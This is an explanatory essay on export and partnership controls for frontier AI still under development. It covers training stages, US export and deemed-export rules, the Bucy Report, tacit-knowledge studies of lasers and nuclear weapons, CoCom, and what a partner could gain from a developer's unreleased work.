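# Export and partnership controls for frontier AI still under development

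## From research to released model, and what an export control does

A country or company that helps build an unfinished AI model may gain the ability to make such models itself, or only the use of one system. Governments care which it gains because a supplier can cut off a user, but nobody can take back what an engineer has learned. The issue arises mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts only a small number of firms that build it, in the United States and China, and puts those two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent. Most others who want to take part need an arrangement with one of those firms or its government. Export controls are the main legal means by which governments limit such arrangements.

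### How a model comes into being

A model begins as an idea about training, such as a change to the network's design, a different mix of data, or a better way to reward correct answers. At this point the idea exists only in notes, conversations and perhaps a few lines of code, and normally only the researcher's team knows of it.

Researchers then test the idea on small models, since a full-sized trial would cost too much. Many ideas fail at this stage, and others work on a small model but not on a large one. The developer builds up a long record of results, including failures, which its staff use to decide what to trust when the expensive run starts. They also draw on this record to write the training recipe, which consists of the data, methods, settings and code used to train the model. Research staff can usually read much of this material, but outsiders almost never can unless the developer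 publishes it.

The large training run, known as pre-training, comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written to inform policy, it takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Before training starts, workers collect, clean and filter the data. The model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, even without knowing how it was trained.

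Developers save copies of the weights during training, so the weights can be copied or stolen well before the model is useful. The training team has access to these copies. Some developers rent computing power from another company, so the copies may also be on that company's machines.

Pre-training yields a base model that has learned a great deal but is still awkward to use. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a product. Staff train the model on worked examples from a particular field, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. They test it between rounds of training and continue until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training but much more labour. It has also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly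 to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger. A partner who sees only the post-training methods may therefore learn much of what distinguishes this year's models from last year's.

Testing is also when outsiders first become involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists outside experts among the people the company consults when it assesses a model's risks.

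An unreleased model is one that a developer has but does not offer to the public, whether or not its training is finished. Some unreleased models already do serious work for the developer's employees, so a model's unreleased status is a poor guide to how raw it is. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes an unreleased model that OpenAI's staff used on long mathematical problems and that, by OpenAI's account, led to the disproof of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures. OpenAI paused access after internal use revealed faults that its tests had missed, and later restored it in limited form.

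Developers release models in two main ways. They can offer hosted access, where customers use the model over a network and the developer keeps the weights, or make an open-weight release, where anyone may download the weights. Open-weight developers still generally withhold their source code and training data, as Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls*.

### Five kinds of collaboration

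Collaborations differ in how early a stage of this process they open to the partner. In the loosest kind, the developer sells access. A foreign ministry or a bank sends requests to the model, receives answers, and learns what the system can do for it. The developer or its government can end the arrangement, and Woodward and Rogoyski stress that this can happen in days, without notice and regardless of alliances.

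Partners who test a model before release get access earlier than ordinary customers, and sometimes with fewer protections in place. In June 2026 one American developer previewed the capabilities of its next models to the US government and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Testers may also need a version with the protections removed, which ordinary customers do not get. When British and American government institutes measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, they compared it with closed American models running with system-level safeguards switched off, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Still, a tester working through hosted access gets scores and examples of behaviour,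 and cannot directly see the training recipe.

Under foreign hosting, the developer places the model in a data centre in the partner's country. The partner may supply the land, power, chips or operating staff. Daily use can look the same as under a sale of access, but a copy of the weights is now in a place where another government has police powers and local people may service the machines. How exposed the weights are depends on who controls the hardware, the encryption keys and physical access to the building.

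In joint research, two teams of model developers plan experiments together, read each other's code and argue about why a result came out as it did. They may never handle a frontier model's weights, but they share know-how, which is knowledge of how to design and make something. Some of it is written down, and some exists only in people's skill.

Joint training is the most extensive form of cooperation. The parties pool data, computing power and staff to produce one model, and each may keep the weights at the end. They can also learn the training methods by using them, including how to rescue a large run when it goes wrong. Joint research and joint training are forms of joint development, in which two or more parties design and build a system together rather than one selling it to another.

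The order reflects how closely the parties work together, but closer work does not necessarily give the partner more. A narrow joint study of how to make a model refuse dangerous requests could teach a partner less about building frontier AI than it would learn in an afternoon from a poorly guarded data centre.

### What an export control does

An export control bars a listed item from going to certain destinations or persons unless the government grants a licence for that particular transfer. Restrictions on the same item can differ by country. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of an item that may go to an ally but not to an adversary. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses.

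To find out whether an export needs a licence, the exporter first finds the item on BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the destination on a chart of countries. An X in the country's row under the item's reason for control means that the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies. BIS's *Part 738*, the chapter of the EAR that explains the list, gives the example of an item worth $10,000 bound for Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence. The exception for shipments up to $5,000 doesn't cover this item, but another exception might, so the exporter has to read its terms.

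If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each recommend approval or refusal. By GAO's count, the part of BIS that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while BIS reported a significantly heavier workload. Policymakers would need to account for this staffing level before requiring licenses for many more AI partnerships.

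American items that are not on the list still fall under the EAR, and Cremean notes that the exporter must consider who will use them and for what. BIS can also tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item.

Each of the list's ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, separates goods, software and technology according to what a buyer can do with them. A machine works in one place and wears out, whereas a program can run on as many computers as its holder likes. Technology, in the legal sense, is the information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and it lets the receiver make or maintain the item without going back to the seller. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from an American research laboratory, explains that "development" covers every stage before serial production. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's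 technology security office, reproduces a definition of technology that includes spoken communication as well as blueprints and formulae.

AI doesn't fit these categories well. Model weights run like software, but the January 2025 rule that first listed them classified them as technology, under the code 4E091 (the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology). The Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing that rule. Hosted access is even harder to classify, because only questions and answers are transferred. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reads the Commerce Department's June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models as a departure from that view.

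For joint work, the rules about people matter as much as the rules about shipments. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the employer as having exported the design to Brazil.

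A US employer needs a licence to show a design to a Brazilian employee only if sending it to Brazil would require one, and permanent residents of the United States are exempt. BIS's *Part 734* counts both a conversation and a visual inspection as a release if they reveal the technology. It excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people cannot readily read. The rule therefore roughly separates using a system from learning how to make one. Letting a foreign colleague use a finished program is not a deemed export, but showing that colleague the source code may be.

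BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) limit each licence application to one foreign person. They call for the person's full employment history, a description of what the person will do with the technology, and a plan for keeping it from colleagues who lack permission. BIS's stated policy is to approve applications when it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the licence conditions.

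The rule also applies after technology has left the United States. In an example on BIS's *Deemed exports* page, an American company sends controlled technology to a firm in one country, and that firm wants to show it to a worker from a second country who is not a permanent employee. The firm must first obtain any licence required to send the technology to the second country. An allied laboratory with an international staff would face this requirement early in any joint project involving controlled technology.

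### Two starting positions

Congress and the executive branch have tried for decades to balance security against export competitiveness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). People who debate controls on unfinished AI tend to start from one of two positions.

Some hold that collaboration on unfinished systems gives away the developer's lead. On this view, a developer's advantage lies more in its ability to make the next model than in any model it has now. Much of that ability is knowledge that can be shared in conversation, such as which experiments failed, which data helped, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Cremean notes that a short snippet of training code can contain a mathematical innovation that significantly improves performance. Cremean is writing about theft, but such code is also easy to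 share with a partner. Even a friendly partner poses a risk, because its employees change jobs, its networks may be weaker than the developer's, and its government's alliances may change. A government can usually agree later to a partnership it first refused, but it cannot take back a method it has shared.

Others hold that AI knowledge spreads anyway and that restrictions do more harm than good. Cremean mostly agrees, arguing that the United States cannot stop development outside its jurisdiction, that nobody can usefully control software already open to all, and that overzealous controls cost American firms foreign revenue and damage relations with allies. A Google memo leaked in 2023 made a commercial version of this argument, that the leading laboratories had "no moat". Allies shut out of joint work also have reason to seek other partners. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states without a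 frontier developer to negotiate guarantees of access, pool regional capability and, as a hedge, keep open-weight models, the strongest of which now come from China.

Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. Cremean mainly addresses controls on AI hardware and software, and a program being available everywhere does not show that the skill to build its successor is equally available. Kimi K3's results partly support both sides. In the British and American tests, it scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of attacks against V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, up from 24 for the best earlier open-weight model. But it achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. Developers behind the frontier therefore do advance without being invited into a partnership, but a gap remained in July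 2026. The scores do not show how much Moonshot worked out for itself and how much it learned from others.

Both camps can agree that a partner learns something. They disagree about lead time, the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, and about how much of it a given collaboration removes. Sharing a method with an ally removes little of the lead if rivals will publish it within two months. But if the developer took two years of failed runs to find the method, sharing it could save the partner most of that time.

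## Why know-how passes through contact more than through products

How much of its lead a developer gives away in a collaboration depends on how people learn to make difficult things. In the 1970s the US Defense Department had to decide which American technology to keep from the Soviet Union, its allies and China, so it put this question to a task force of officials and industry executives. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is better known as the Bucy Report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Its main claim is that companies pass on much more technology by teaching it than by selling products.

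### The Bucy Report

Four panels studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as microchips. They considered every stage from basic research to maintenance, and all four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most. Companies acquire this know-how slowly and seldom give it away by accident, but they can teach it.

In the panels' experience, teaching takes repeated contact. The receiver asks for particular information, tries it out, learns from the attempt and comes back with more questions. This normally goes on for several years, until the receiver can do the work alone. The task force called such relationships active, and the sustained teaching within them is active transfer. In a passive relationship, the owner hands over only what it already makes widely available, such as sales literature or a finished product. The task force concluded that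 more active relationships transfer more know-how.

Each panel rated 17 ways of passing on technology, and the task force put them in order:

| Rating | Ways of passing on technology, most effective first |
|---|---|
| High from all four panels | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with ongoing contact |
| Mixed or intermediate | Training in high-technology areas; processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
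| Low from all four panels | Licences without know-how; products sold without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

A turnkey factory is one that the supplier builds, equips and hands over ready to run. Licences appear at three different levels because some include teaching on how to make the product, while a patent licence alone only gives a company permission to make it. The task force warned that the name of a relationship is often misleading, and that officials should look at how much know-how it transfers.

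Joint development isn't in the ranking because the panels drew their list mostly from dealings with Eastern Europe. They noted that joint development and joint production were more common than turnkey factories in dealings with Western countries and Japan. The task force considered both highly effective at transferring know-how, since partners who develop something together exchange current design knowledge, while a finished product contains only what its makers knew when they designed it.

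Even good teaching fails if the receiver can't use what it learns. The task force set three conditions for the receiver: a clear goal with enough resources behind it, competent people who will apply the technology themselves, and an infrastructure that can supply parts, instruments and equipment. It believed the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met all three. These conditions imply that a joint AI project gives more to a company with its own chips and experienced researchers than to a ministry that has neither.

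The panels also found that engineers could rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. (Unlike engine makers, AI developers can copy a product by training one model on another's outputs.) The task force therefore advised the government to free most product sales from controls and judge the rest by what a product lets its buyer do, since a buyer's promise about its use proves little. It made exceptions for products of direct military significance, products that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance information, and "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

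Bucy's task force gave this advice partly for administrative reasons. The export office received more than two hundred applications a day, about a tenth of them for Communist countries, and seemed to the task force to give routine sales as much attention as teaching arrangements. The task force accepted that freeing products from control would let some undesirable technology out, but thought this worthwhile because it would give officials time to examine the few transactions that mattered.

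### What controls can do for lead time

All this was meant to protect lead time. The task force estimated lead time by comparing the American position with what the other country could already manufacture and how fast it was improving. A country with a reasonable technical base improves on its own, but it improves faster when others teach it.

Lead time also shrinks even when nobody teaches the follower anything. The leader must find each improvement by itself, while the follower gains from both its own work and whatever has become common knowledge.

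The task force distinguished two kinds of progress. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that people make in their daily work, at a fairly steady rate as experience builds up. Revolutionary advances are jumps based on a new concept, and years of small improvements might not reach the same level.

Where two countries are on the same evolutionary path, the task force advised officials to compare what the receiver would gain at once with what it would soon learn anyway. Officials could approve the export once the difference was small. But if the United States was ahead because of a revolutionary advance, the task force advised them to withhold its key elements from everyone except certain allies. Such an advance is easier to protect because few people have mastered it and its owners know it is valuable. Rivals may also need to gain experience in an unfamiliar field before they can use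 it.

This advice is hard to follow with AI still under development. A researcher who finds that a new way of rewarding answers helps a small model can't yet tell whether the method is a minor improvement or the start of a new kind of system. An official reviewing a proposed partnership would know even less. By the time the answer is clear, the partner's staff may have been working with the method for months.

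### Limits of the report's evidence

Bucy's group ranked design and manufacturing know-how well above applied research and development, which it thought significant only in selected areas. Read literally, this ranking counts against strict controls on unfinished AI, since joint work on an unfinished model is development. But how much development know-how matters depends on where the difficulty lies in each industry. The jet-engine panel placed the critical part of its technology in design and development, while the semiconductor panel placed it in manufacturing.

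AI has no separate manufacturing stage. The large training run both completes a model's development and produces the model, and copies then cost almost nothing. A training recipe is therefore both a design document and a manufacturing process, so the report's ranking of one over the other hardly applies to it.

The jet-engine industry was also the only one of the four in which companies' own secrecy had kept know-how from foreign firms. The task force attributed this to the small number of suppliers, long development times and large investments, though a recent incident had made it doubt that even this secrecy was effective. In the other industries, some companies sold know-how that their competitors considered secret, often for cash or for exclusive access to a state-run market. Frontier AI also has few suppliers and heavy investment, but its development cycles are short. A developer that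 needs money for its next model could find a foreign partner's offer as tempting as the chip makers did.

The ranking rests on judgement. The task force called it "obviously arbitrary" and warned readers against treating it as a measurement, though it took some confidence from how closely the panels agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because executives from companies such as McDonnell Douglas, General Electric and Perkin-Elmer dominated the panels. They knew from experience how technology moves, but their companies also stood to sell more if the government freed product sales. The task force also considered allies almost entirely as places from which know-how might leak to Communist countries, so it says little about what an ally gains for itself.

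### Lasers that would not work

Sociologists have tested the same idea on real cases. Their term for what people know but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, is tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is a common example, because nobody learns it from written instructions.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated it in 1968, kept it secret for two years and then announced it. The laser was cheap and small, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the North American scientists they had learned from.

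Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges. Four of the twelve links that carried useful information involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Two scientists told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

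In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what visitors picked up. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode so long that its electrical properties stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

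Sometimes the experts didn't know what mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

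Applying this to export controls raises two difficulties. First, Collins acknowledged that the laser was probably an unusually good case for the thesis, because it was new and involved a lot of practical work. Second, scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that scientists publish enough to show they have done something but never enough for others to do it. University laboratories that saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Written sources therefore failed because of ordinary secrecy as well as the limits of language, and Collins's evidence doesn't separate the two. A partner entitled to see everything gets past the secrecy, even without being taught.

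A later case suggests that the difficulty of putting know-how into words matters too. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result. Collins attributes at least some of that delay to a failure to transfer tacit knowledge.

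### Copying the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because governments had strong reasons to spend whatever it took to copy them. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how the ability to design these weapons developed and spread in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which is also a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

The physicists who started the American project thought the design work would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the only difficulty was producing the nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory called for eighteen scientists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about three thousand, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated.

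The Soviet Union then tried to copy the bomb from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description. The Soviet team still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. MacKenzie notes that the documents did save some work, because they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

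Britain had the contact that the Soviet Union lacked. More than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. Britain still took five years to build a bomb. If contact were decisive, it should have finished well ahead of the Soviet Union.

MacKenzie offers several explanations. Other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on nuclear material. The team had left its written records in America and had to repeat experiments to recover the numbers. Its members also had not worked on every part of the original project, so they knew what some components should be like but not how to make them. For a joint AI project, this suggests that what a partner's staff learn depends heavily on which jobs they do.

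In the United States, the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two weapons tests failed badly. These failures are not strong evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a new design. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test. China did so after about nine years, apparently without help from anyone who had designed a successful weapon.

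*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, reasonably concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme without stopping it. The programme fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that a newcomer can draw on skills from neighbouring fields, such as civilian nuclear power, and can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is. Withholding contact therefore delays the other side, and the length of the delay depends on what it already knows how to do.

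### What happened when governments applied controls

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. The Bucy Report influenced American policy towards those lists, but its influence had an unintended result.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes how the Defense Department used the Bucy report's emphasis on know-how as the basis for a list of militarily critical technologies. Bucy's group had wanted a much shorter list of controlled products. But the same know-how often serves both civilian and military purposes, so focusing on it made the line between the two harder to draw, and the controls grew. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling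 personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

The report itself had provided a basis for this by arguing that even commercial use of computers trained Soviet programmers and prepared the country to exploit advanced technology. If using a product teaches people that much, the case for lifting controls on products is weaker. A rule against sharing AI know-how could expand in the same way, from training methods to ordinary technical support and then to use of the model.

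CoCom also failed to make its members comply with its controls. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, which a shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba at first refused, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The machines were close to what Bucy's group meant by keystone equipment, and the sale shows how much damage a product can do when the buyer already has the rest of the production line. When the United States responded to weak enforcement by extending its own controls to allied companies, it caused political crises with its allies.

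Soviet intelligence services were also effective at acquiring technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through them, by open or secret means. The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to estimate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The department had an interest in alarming figures, but even half that loss would be large for channels the Bucy Report considered weak. Some of the loss did come through active help from companies based in the United States and West Germany, which assisted in building the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory.

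On this account, the Soviet Union's main obstacle was its inability to use what it obtained. By the time its engineers had copied a Western plant, the technology was out of date. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns. Bucy's task force had wrongly assumed that the Soviet economy was well placed to absorb the know-how it received.

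Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits the controls with a critical part in the West's success. *Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that they probably delayed Soviet military progress, but finds their effect hard to separate from that of Soviet inefficiency. China is less inefficient than the Soviet Union was. Its companies are absorbing restricted technology and improving on it, so they would probably learn more from the same contact than Soviet factories did.

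### Twenty-five years of contact in Beijing

Active transfer has also happened in AI over many years, openly and with the knowledge of the US and Chinese governments. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, later named Microsoft Research Asia. The laboratory recruited from Chinese universities, took on many student interns and ran joint doctoral programmes. Young researchers learned there by working beside experienced ones, much as the Bucy panels would have expected.

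Many of them later moved to Chinese companies. Ya-Qin Zhang, an early head of the laboratory, became president of the search company Baidu. Wang Jian, a senior manager there, founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Tang Xiao'ou, who had led a computer vision research group, co-founded the face-recognition company SenseTime. A younger researcher, Daya Guo, the first-named author of the paper on DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, trained in a doctoral programme that the laboratory ran jointly with Sun Yat-sen University.

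Knowledge also flowed the other way. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at the laboratory published the residual network. A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, and researchers had found that adding layers beyond a certain depth made the results worse, even on the training data. The residual network solved this by giving each block of layers a shortcut that adds the block's input, x, to what its layers compute, F(x), so the block outputs F(x) + x. The layers then need to learn only a correction to the input, and a block with nothing useful to add can make F(x) close to zero and pass x on almost unchanged.

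"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", a 2015 paper from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, described a 152-layer network trained with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. The network won that year's ImageNet competition in image recognition. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, uses the same kind of shortcut, so American developers have relied on a result from Beijing ever since. Kaiming He, the paper's lead author, moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States and later to MIT. His three co-authors went to Chinese companies.

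The residual network spread around the world within months through a paper, because its central idea fits in one line of algebra. The ability to find such an idea, and to train students who might find the next one, took years of working together to pass on. This history doesn't show what China would have achieved without the laboratory, because the laboratory's recruits were already among the country's best students and many would have done well elsewhere.

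Microsoft came to treat unreleased models differently from ordinary research. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Who works with whom now

Contact between American and Chinese researchers takes place mostly inside the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 38 per cent of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures cover universities as well as companies, and many of the Chinese graduates went on to do doctorates in the United States. But they show that an American laboratory that excluded everyone educated in China would lose a large part of the field's talent.

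Formal collaboration between American and Chinese institutions is much rarer. WIRED counted 141 papers with authors at both among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, about 3 per cent. The count leaves out former colleagues who talk but don't publish together. It also covers only work meant for publication, from which a partner would learn less than from a developer's private experiments.

Chinese developers depend less on foreign training than they once did. A Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Restricting contact would withhold less from China today than it would have twenty years ago, because China already has people who can teach the necessary skills.

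### Does AI need contact at all?

Lessons from engines and lasers may not apply to AI researchers, who work mainly with code and text. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves classify computer files as explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy without meeting. MacKenzie adds that copying a program is much easier than writing one.

The objection is right about an important part of the work. Collins's laser builders failed because their diagrams left out details, such as the length of a wire, that nobody had thought to record. The full training code must contain every setting the computer needs to run it, including those whose importance its developers haven't noticed. A partner who copies the code, the data and the record of experiments gets all of them without any conversation. The Bucy panels put engineering documents in the middle of their ranking, but for AI a complete set of files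 belongs near the top.

Files still leave out much of what a team knows. Training code often depends on a particular cluster of machines, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to rescue a failing run. A record of experiments shows which ideas a team tried, but it may not explain why they dropped one or which result they doubted. Weapons designers describe similar judgement. Dennis reports that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. AI researchers probably learn faster because they can run many experiments in a week, but they too improve by seeing their own guesses fail.

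The need for contact also declines as a technique gets older. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and later anyone could buy a machine for it. AI has gone through the same change several times. Training a large neural network was once a craft few people had mastered, and a student can now do a small version with free software. Contact is therefore most useful to a partner when a method is new and its inventors are still working out why it succeeds. Joint work on an unreleased model is likely to give the partner access to that stage.

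## What a partner gains from unfinished AI work

A partner in joint development would see much of the material that a developer withholds from the public, so what is withheld is a good guide to what a partner could gain. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its research for eleven weeks. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, figures on computing use, internal analyses and about fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic then cut from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic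 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### What a project holds besides the released model

A partner that obtains a copy of the weights saved late in pre-training can skip the most expensive stage and do the post-training itself. It still needs the files that describe the network, enough chips to run and post-train the model, and staff who know how. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pre-training as the stage that creates a model's abilities and later training as a way of drawing them out.

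How long such a copy stays useful depends on how quickly pre-training improves. OpenAI tracks this with log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results about 0.76. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, although almost three years separate them. On this measure, a copy of GPT-4's base model would have remained a reasonable starting point for post-training until late 2025. OpenAI's scores then improved steeply in 2026, and the same copy would have lost much of its value within months. (The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how its models divide up text after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this.)

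Developers also keep versions of their models without safeguards, mostly for testing. Sometimes the safeguards are the only difference between such a version and a public one. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, except that Fable has added safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI development. A partner would need only chips or a login to use the unguarded version at once, for attacks as well as for defence. It would learn little about training, though a model that answers every question about AI development might help its researchers. The advantage lasts until models that anyone can download reach the same level. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI's tracking page, *Open-weight models*, put them six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

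For a partner that wants to build its own models, the training recipe is worth more. Much of a recipe concerns data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what the field calls algorithmic progress, with a partial exception for recent advances in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 test of this idea. The experimenters took one openly published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The newest data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a partner could adopt a developer's data methods and keep its own model design. It would still need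 chips and the data itself, which a description of filtering methods doesn't supply.

A partner with records of failed experiments can avoid repeating the failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people METR interviewed about trying to speed up the training of a small model had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Failures at a large developer can cost much more, because some appear only in big runs, as Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has pointed out. To use the records, a partner needs researchers who can judge which results apply to its own models.

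Records of old failures can also mislead a partner. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that reasoning training would probably have been useless on a model as small as GPT-2, yet it became very important for later models. A developer that tried it in 2019 might have recorded it as a failure.

Training environments are sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises by trial and reward. Epoch AI counts them as part of the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. A partner can train its own model in them, but the model must already succeed sometimes, or it receives no rewards to learn from. An environment stops being useful to a model that solves nearly all of its tasks, but a partner whose model is some way behind can still benefit from environments that the leader's model has outgrown.

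Developers use internal tests to check whether a change to a model has helped. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores on one such test gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but Microsoft, as a partner, has the test itself. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores could be compared directly because both companies divide text in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the score, called Microsoft's access a special case. OpenAI drew the test from its own internal code, so a partner that has the test also has a sample of that code. To use the test, a partner needs only a model to run it on. The test remains useful as long as its text stays out of the training data, and Pachocki expects measures of this kind to stay useful longer than ordinary benchmarks, which models soon master.

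The last item is the code that runs training across many thousands of chips. It becomes outdated as training scales up. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes OpenAI's system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on the exact software it used for GPT-4. A partner's engineers must also adapt the code to their own cluster. A partner with a tenth of the leader's chips may get more use from the leader's previous generation of code, which the leader no longer guards as closely.

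### How far internal models are ahead

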